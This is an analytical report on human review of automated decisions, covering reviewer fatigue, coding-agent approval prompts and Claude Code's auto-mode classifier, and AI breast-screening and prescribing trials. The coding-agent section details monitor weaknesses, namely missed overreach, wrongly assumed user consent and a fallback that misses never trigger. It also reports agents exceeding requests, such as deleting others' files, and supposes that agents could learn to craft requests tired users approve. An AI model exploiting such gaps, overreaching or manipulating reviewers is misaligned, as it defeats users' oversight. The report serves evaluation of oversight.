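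The system can use a reviewer's record only if someone soon finds out which answers were right. Mou and colleagues test late, wrong and missing feedback, but an interval cancer, which is diagnosed between screenings, appears far too late for the system to detect that a radiologist was tired on a particular afternoon. If the system sends fewer cases to a reviewer who has just made mistakes, it also gets less evidence about whether that reviewer has recovered, which may be a trap like the one Saketos and colleagues describe.

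The five methods pursue different goals, and their developers tested them on different data.

| Method | What it tries to achieve | Data | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | Lowest cost of errors within each reviewer's limit | Fraud alerts | Simulated analysts |
| Wu and colleagues | Highest accuracy with fixed long-run shares | Tables, images and text | Simulated agents and recorded human labels |
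| Saketos and colleagues | Lowest total cost of errors, reviews and waiting | Synthetic cases, math problems and medical exam questions | Simulated experts who are always right |
| Zhang and colleagues | Highest accuracy within a range for people's share | Four image collections | Simulated reviewers with preset fatigue curves |
| Mou and colleagues | Fewest errors as the reviewer's accuracy changes | Photos, chest X-rays and online posts | Simulated experts, some with accuracy curves from real annotators |

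None of these tests had people working through a live queue. Alves and colleagues explain that researchers simulate the experts because almost no large public data sets include judgments from several of them. A buyer would need to know whether the simulated limits and fatigue match those of their own staff, and whether reviewers behave differently once they notice software is rationing their cases.

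### What to report

An average waiting time doesn't show how long the longest waits are. In the queue example with an average of 20 minutes, one case in 20 takes more than an hour. At 122 tasks an hour, one in 20 takes more than three hours. An evaluation should report the time within which 95% or 99% of cases get an answer, and compare it with how long a case can safely wait.

Reports need to give waiting times alongside the *unanswered share*, the share of handed-over cases that time out before a reviewer answers. Suppose reviewers answer 80 of 100 cases within ten minutes and the other 20 time out after half an hour. In a report that included only answered cases, it would be true that every answer came within ten minutes. Reports should also give the number of unanswered cases in which the system went on waiting, stopped or acted by itself, and how many of those went wrong.

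Evaluators should break down errors by reviewers' workload, because most cases arrive when reviewers are busy. Suppose reviewers get 10% of cases wrong in 20 quiet hours with five cases each, and 30% wrong in four busy hours with 50 cases each. Averaging the hourly error rates gives 13%, but reviewers got 23% of all cases wrong. Busy hours may also bring harder cases, as a power cut does, so planting test cases of equal difficulty in quiet and busy hours would help to isolate the effect of workload. The breakdown should also include the machine's decisions, because if the threshold for handing over cases changes with the length of the queue, the machine decides more doubtful cases itself when reviewers are busy.

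Evaluators should also raise the load until the system fails, and report the load at which it failed. The reviewer in the queue example can't keep up with more than 133 tasks an hour, but waits become long even below that limit. If a company grew from 100 tasks an hour to 130, its customers would wait more than three hours on average for a reviewer's answer.

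## Approval prompts in coding agents

Most of the difficulties described so far occur together when a coding agent asks its user for permission. The requests are frequent, the reviewer is busy, and dangerous requests are rare enough for the prevalence effect to be a concern. Anthropic has published data on how Claude Code's users handle these requests and has since replaced most of the prompts with an automatic check.

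### How users treat the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only that one would approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% reject about 30 in 1,000, but the approval rate doesn't show whether the dangerous command is among them.

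Anthropic compares approval prompts with the plans Claude Code can write before it starts work. Users reject 3% of the prompts and 39% of the plans, so they evidently read the plans. But a user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, while they seldom have a reason to object to a command that runs the tests. Some of the gap therefore comes from what people are judging, and the rest may come from how much attention they pay.

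Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

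Three of the 16 participants in the study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

Even an attentive user may not get enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One such prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026)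 finds that most approval prompts in commercial products are raw commands on a single line like this one, and that this design gives users the least information of those it surveys.

### The automatic check

Auto mode, which replaces approval prompts in Claude Code, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In this mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions. It mostly judges shell commands and actions that use the network, because file reads and most edits inside the project folder skip it.

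As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action at length before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action.

Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what an employee wanted.

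| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks by about 95%, but it also lets through more than twice as many of the actions the check is meant to stop. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because an agent that is blocked on one in twelve harmless actions would be little better than one that keeps asking for approval.

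When auto mode blocks an action, it usually doesn't prompt the user. The agent receives a reason and either looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user directly. According to Anthropic's current documentation, approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the prompted action. If no user is available, the agent continues without the blocked action.

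This fallback hands control to a person after repeated blocks, not when there is doubt about a particular action. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked by mistake, an agent would need about 5,000 of them to collect 20 mistaken blocks, and any three given actions would all be blocked by chance about once in 16 million times. In practice, blocks come in clusters. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows does not increase either count, so the fallback does not protect against misses.

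Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Users therefore get fewer questions as well as fewer permission prompts, and benchmarks such as HiL-Bench show how much can depend on those questions. An evaluation of auto mode should count the mistakes a question would have prevented as well as the dangerous commands the classifier stops.

### The planted-command study

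To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

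Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both the tester and auto mode blocked 137 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
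| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added almost nothing by reviewing the commands that auto mode allowed. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% (six of 116) of those it missed. If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The code wasn't the testers' own, and a mistake couldn't destroy their work or their employer's database, so real developers would probably catch more dangerous commands. But the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. To match the check, real users would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Low stakes could easily explain part of that gap, but are unlikely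 to explain all of it.

The check's 89% is as open to doubt as the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic sells the product, ran the evaluation and used the result to justify a change of default. It doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the 1,053 trials would be much weaker evidence about the check than about the people, because the check would have judged the same few commands repeatedly. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked commands needlessly in the same test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% makes it unlikely that the check scored well by blocking too much, but that figure comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

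People also did worse as sessions went on. Even early in a session, they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. The stakes were equally low throughout, so low stakes alone can't explain the decline, although boredom may build up faster on a stranger's project. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points and don't measure how far any one person's attention fell.

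### Harm in real sessions

For its second comparison, from May to June 2026, Anthropic examined real work sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 on a ten-point scale, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

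These sessions had real consequences, unlike the testers', but users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommended, and still recommends, that people review the agent's actions themselves when changing important production systems. If users followed that advice, the manual group had the riskiest work and would have had more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. Users' choices could also have raised harm in the auto-mode group, since people who switched to it may have given the agent longer and more ambitious tasks.

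The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. Anthropic doesn't publish those rates, but suppose the systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. The reported percentages would then give about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven in auto mode, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Because so many users had written broad rules, some harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run without any prompt, whereas auto mode sets the broadest rules aside. The comparison is useful evidence about how people used the two modes, but much weaker evidence about the quality of human review.

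### Why the miss rates can't be compared

Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in the August study and 17% of overreaching actions in March. The check had a different task in each test, so the six-point difference does not show that it improved.

The 52 actions in the March test came from real sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). That request didn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. There is no such doubt about the user's consent when a command is planted, because nobody asked for it.

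The March figure is also imprecise. It amounts to about nine misses, and with so few cases the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample excludes overreaching actions that no employee noticed, which is the selection problem that affects unchecked cases generally.

In an independent test, the miss rate varied widely between coding agents. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Many requests left a limit unstated. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The automatic checks approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%).

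For 132 of these 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up contained the rule that the action broke. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's check now missed 8%, Codex's 20% to 26% and Qwen Code's 20%. Needless blocks fell too, from 42% to 2% in Claude Code.

| Test of an automatic check | What the check had to stop | Missed |
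|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands planted in artificial projects | 11% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 24 actions that mostly broke unstated limits | 54% |
| The same 24 actions, with the limits stated | Actions that broke stated limits | 8% |

The versions of the check and the models behind it also differed. Even with the same check, the miss rate depends on the mix of cases. A check that misses 5% of obvious dangers and 40% of subtle ones will miss 12% overall if a fifth of the cases are subtle, and 22.5% if half are. The miss rate also varies by chance. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 actions through Claude Code's check three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

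Estimating the risk to a user requires both the check's miss rate and how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If five of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous, a check that misses 17% of them lets through fewer than one on average. If it also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, it stops about 40 of those. Roughly nine in ten blocks are then mistakes, and a user who saw only the blocks might reasonably consider the check a nuisance.

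The test by Yang and colleagues also suggests that user approval could add information about limits the request leaves unstated. A classifier can't detect those limits, but the user may know whose files they meant. People are poor at noticing a dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, but they know best what they want, and they may be able to convey it more effectively before the work begins. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

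### Stepping in without approving every action

Users can supervise an agent without approving its commands one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode existed, reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

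Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, though it notes that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

The reasons for interrupting only modestly support the idea that these users are guarding against danger. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study has no separate count of those. Watching an agent also becomes harder as it works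 for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes.

On complex tasks, the agent stopped to consult users more often than they interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
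| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was a request for approval. In most of the others, the agent asked the user for information or a decision, which takes more thought than clicking "yes". Claude sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the figures don't measure how often it should have asked.

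Other companies report that automatic checks greatly reduce interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked after the other three. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. That test used different cases from those behind the other miss rates.

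The coding tool company Cursor has a similar check. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. They compare this with some business customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 7% is a share of chats across all users, while the 40% is a share of actions at selected companies. Cursor's figures also measure only how rarely the tool interrupts people, and a check could eliminate interruptions by approving everything.

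### Fewer prompts, or more help for the reviewer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all conclude that people should approve fewer actions and that software should check the rest. Anthropic's February study also argues against laws or standards that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. This position also has support from outside companies with a product to sell. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. It calls for human decisions at points defined by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let through 11%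 of the dangerous commands.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that current approval prompts work badly but draw a different lesson, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging actions that arrive faster than anyone can follow. The user falls back on quick habits, approves what looks fluent and gradually loses touch with the work. When something goes wrong, the user has to step in with little recent practice and without knowing what the agent has been doing. Mitchell et al. trace this argument to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation".

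Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If a company treats users' approvals as evidence of good work and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed requests that tired people accept. The approval data suggest that a click on "yes" would be a very poor training signal.

Mitchell and colleagues propose designing agents around what the reviewer needs in order to think. An agent could ask the user to record a judgment before showing its recommendation, or ask what assumption an approval depends on. It could also wait until a unit of work is finished and present it for review all at once. Employers could plant known errors, give reviewers breaks when they start to miss those errors, and have people regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the reviewer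 from anyone who benefits from an approval. This is impossible for a developer working alone, who always benefits when the agent continues working.

The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that people will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs authorization as it goes. It also argues that better explanations won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and explanations can increase misplaced trust. It rejects the view that better-aligned models will soon make oversight unnecessary.

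The argument is strongest for what happens within a long session, where the planted-command study found that people caught fewer dangerous commands over time. Its claim about lasting loss of skill is less certain, because the results from colonoscopy are mixed. The proposed remedies are also mostly untested on coding agents. Breaks, for instance, might restore the early catch rate of 17%, but people would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

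*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a better prompt helps. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

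| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganized that information, lowered unsafe approvals by about eight percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. People would probably miss a larger share in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are far rarer.

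The better prompt took about twice as long as the short one, which would be hard to accept if Claude Code still showed prompts as often as it used to. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, a hundred short prompts a day would take a user 27 minutes and a hundred better ones would take 55, but ten better ones would take less than six minutes. Showing fewer prompts can therefore leave time for the slower, more informative reviews that Mitchell and colleagues want, and their remedies include automatic pre-checks and limits on what needs approval.

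The two positions still differ on what users do between prompts. Anthropic expects them to keep watching and to intervene when it matters, while Mitchell and colleagues expect them to stop watching. The difference would show in Claude Code's fallback, because a user may return after an hour away to a prompt about an action that the check has just blocked, and a single approval turns auto mode back on. Anthropic has not published figures on how often users approve these prompts or how often those approvals are correct.

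## Study designs and what each can show

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how people will behave in a job that researchers have seldom observed. Much of the medical evidence has the same gap. A handover system changes reviewers' work, because they may get harder cases, see the machine's labels or lose the colleague who used to check their work. The designs below run roughly from studies in which nobody does this changed job to studies in which people do it with real patients. This order is a poor guide to quality in other respects, since researchers can learn more about the machine from a good simulation than from a careless rollout.

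### Simulation and silent running

In a *retrospective simulation*, researchers run software on old cases with known outcomes and calculate what a handover rule would have done, as in the Norwegian calculations. They can compare dozens of rules with little effort, but every human decision they use was made under the old way of working. In *silent running*, researchers run the software on live cases but hide its output, as in the NHS chest X-ray trial. This tests the software on current equipment, but reviewers still work as before.

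*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI (unrelated to Google's models), a study of 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. The study combined silent running with one live step. The usual double reading and arbitration took place without the AI's output. If the software recommended recalling a woman whom the readers had decided not to recall, two or three senior readers looked at her exam again, with the suspicious regions marked. They reviewed 1,345 exams this way, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

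The labor savings came from simulation. The researchers specified 17 workflows in advance and worked out the results of each. Four of them show the range, with changes measured against routine double reading:

| Workflow | Cancers found | Recall rate | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of exams that only the AI flagged (live) | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both see no need for a recall | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
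| Both of the above (the primary workflow) | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |

The 31% saving assumes that one person does each extra review. Each additional person adds about 6% to the readings, so the saving falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three. Two or three people did the reviews in Aberdeen, so the headline result combines the 11 cancers they found with the workload of a single reviewer, who might not have found them all. But counting readings exaggerates the extra work, because 63% of these reviews took 30 seconds or less, and an ordinary reading there takes 30 to 60 seconds.

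de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes changes in workload don't affect readers' performance. In Aberdeen, a first reader who saw nothing suspicious knew that a colleague would also read the exam. In the primary workflow, only software would stand behind that reader in most cases. The reader might then look harder, or might lean on the software. If people doing the new job found about 9% fewer cancers (11 of 117), the whole gain in detection would disappear.

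Routine screening may also have changed during the study. It detected 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in an earlier study at the same center. De Vries and colleagues suggest that readers may have performed better because they knew about the evaluation, although delays in screening during the pandemic could also explain the rise.

Running the software on live cases exposed problems that a simulation on stored images would probably have missed. A computer session that timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software. Of the exams it did receive, 1,260, or about one in ten, fell outside its approved uses. Those exams would still need two readers, which would cut the saving from 31% to about 28% across all the exams received.

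### Paired comparisons

A *paired comparison* applies both the old and new methods to every case, as the Córdoba trial did. Both methods assess the same women, so chance differences in who has cancer don't affect the comparison, and the study can be much smaller. De Vries and colleagues calculated that they needed only 65 cancers to compare detection this way, or about 6,700 women at Aberdeen's rate.

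Studies differ in how much of the changed job people actually do. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's results. The consensus meeting also received exams that only the AI had scored as suspicious, so the AI changed the meeting but not the initial reading. In the Córdoba study, radiologists read a list from which software had removed the low-risk exams. But every woman also had a standard double reading, so no all-clear depended on the software alone.

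That second reading protects patients but leaves researchers with less information. When either method finds a cancer, doctors treat it, so it can't surface later as an interval cancer that counts against the method that missed it. A paired study can therefore compare what the two methods find, but it can't show how many interval cancers each would have left if used alone.

### When readers choose the cases

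An *observational rollout* puts a system into ordinary use and compares cases handled with and without it. This comparison can mislead because whoever decides which cases get the system may base the decision on how easy each case looks.

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Its 119 radiologists could read any exam in their usual software or in an AI viewer that showed the "normal" tags and the "safety net" alerts. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

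The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists read the normal-tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images together. As a result, normal-tagged exams made up 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the control group. Radiologists found about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams and 14.2 per 1,000 untagged ones. At those rates, the difference in mix alone would produce about 5.9 cancers per 1,000 exams in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group, so an AI with no effect on cancer detection would have appeared to reduce it.

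Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with *overlap weighting*. They estimated each exam's *propensity*, the chance of it being in the AI group given who read it and whether the software tagged it normal. They then weighted each exam in the AI group by 1 minus its propensity, and each exam in the control group by its propensity. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 normal-tagged exams. Each of those 90 counts as 0.1 and each of the other 10 as 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9. Pairs who always or never used the viewer have almost no influence on the result.

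| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall. Adjusting for the tag can't explain the change in recalls, because tagged exams seldom lead to a recall and the AI group had more tagged exams. Most of the change presumably comes from adjusting for which radiologists read the exams, as would happen if radiologists who recall more women also used the AI viewer more.

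The favorable result therefore depends on the weighting. It held in several checks, including adjustments for age and breast density. In another check, the researchers replaced the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect, and the analysis gave an effect of 0.8%. The interval for that figure runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias could be more than half as large as the reported gain, although the researchers conclude that none remains. Weighting also corrects only for reasons that someone recorded. If a radiologist opened a difficult exam and then switched viewers, the data wouldn't show why.

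PRAIM's main advantage over a simulation is that it records how people responded to the software. Radiologists saw safety-net alerts on 2,233 exams and changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

The effect of the normal tag is less clear. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged exams, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The tag could have caused this gap by making radiologists less careful. Their choices about which exams to open in which viewer could also have caused it, and with so few cancers, much of it could be due to chance.

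Eisemann and colleagues returned to simulation to estimate what would happen if nobody read the tagged exams. Clearing them all would have cut reading by 56.7%, with detection still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. But that calculation counts as lost only the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, and leaves out any they overlooked, perhaps because of the tag.

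### Random assignment

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, AI software sorted exams for one or two readers and marked suspicious findings. The number of women comes from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

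| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They read most exams without a second reader, and the interval cancer results don't suggest that they missed more cancers. This eases the concern that someone who reads a list of low-risk exams alone will stop expecting to find anything. The software's marks may have helped, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of single reading.

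But at least one radiologist read every exam in MASAI, so the study didn't test a rule like Córdoba's, which clears exams without a reader. Gommers, quoted by ecancer, says the study does not support replacing professionals with AI.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because only interval cancers count as misses here. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. With the control group's 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on any fall in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

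Random assignment takes time and many participants. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The counts above give 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. Gommers and colleagues needed two more years of follow-up to count the interval cancers.

If a trial assigns women rather than clinics, the same radiologists may read exams in both groups. Any lasting change in their skill would then affect both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. A trial that assigned whole clinics could detect such a change, but it would need many clinics. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so its results may not apply to trainees.

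### Noninferiority and who sets the margin

MASAI tested interval cancers for noninferiority, and the Córdoba trial did the same for recalls. The result of a noninferiority test depends on the margin, the largest worsening the researchers decide in advance to accept. The new system passes if the unfavorable end of its 95% interval is within the margin.

MASAI used a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's interval cancer rate to the control group's had to lie below 1.2. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%.

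The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show a reduction in interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, although ecancer reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

The investigators chose the margin based on "the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload", according to a copy of the trial's registration, Veeva's *Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*. They were prepared to accept some additional interval cancers in return for less reading for radiologists. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would be 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 19 in a group the size of MASAI's. The women who would bear that risk might prefer a smaller margin than a clinic short of radiologists would.

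Margins on different outcomes are hard to compare as percentages. PRAIM's 10% margin for a fall in detection permitted more missed cancers per 1,000 women than MASAI's 20% margin did. PRAIM's control group found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and 10% of that is 0.57. The two trials' counts aren't equivalent, because some cancers missed at screening don't surface within two years. Still, readers need to know how many people a margin represents to judge whether it is acceptable.

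Small losses can also accumulate from one noninferiority test to the next. Suppose each new version of a program has 10% more interval cancers than the last, and each passes a noninferiority test with a 20% margin against its predecessor. After three new versions, the interval cancer rate would be 1.33 times the original (1.1³). Testing every version against the original double reading would catch this.

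### Staged release

A *staged release* gives a system more independence in steps. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to their skin. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, the app handles mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages, as the company describes them:

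| Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case after the app has prescribed, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the app can move to the next stage only if it agrees with doctors 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The agreement lasts 12 months, and every party must sign any change to the safety protocol. It also specifies that the arrangement is not a state endorsement.

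These targets can rule out only fairly common problems. By the rule of three, if 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. The evidence on harm to patients is weaker. Doctors can stop a bad prescription among the first 100, so a lack of harm at that stage is partly due to them. If the second stage ends at the 500th patient overall, only 400 people will have received prescriptions that no doctor had approved. If none of them comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.75%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 67% chance of not appearing among those 400.

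The sample is also too small to test the 95% target precisely. If the doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A simple agreement rate counts a disagreement over the strength of a cream the same as an overlooked allergy. Because the doctors see the app's prescription before they judge it, they may agree with it more often than if they had examined the patient first.

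Utah used a similar plan in an earlier pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10% of later ones. Even if the first 250 contained no errors, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent in May before the acne pilot began, the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that such plans make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

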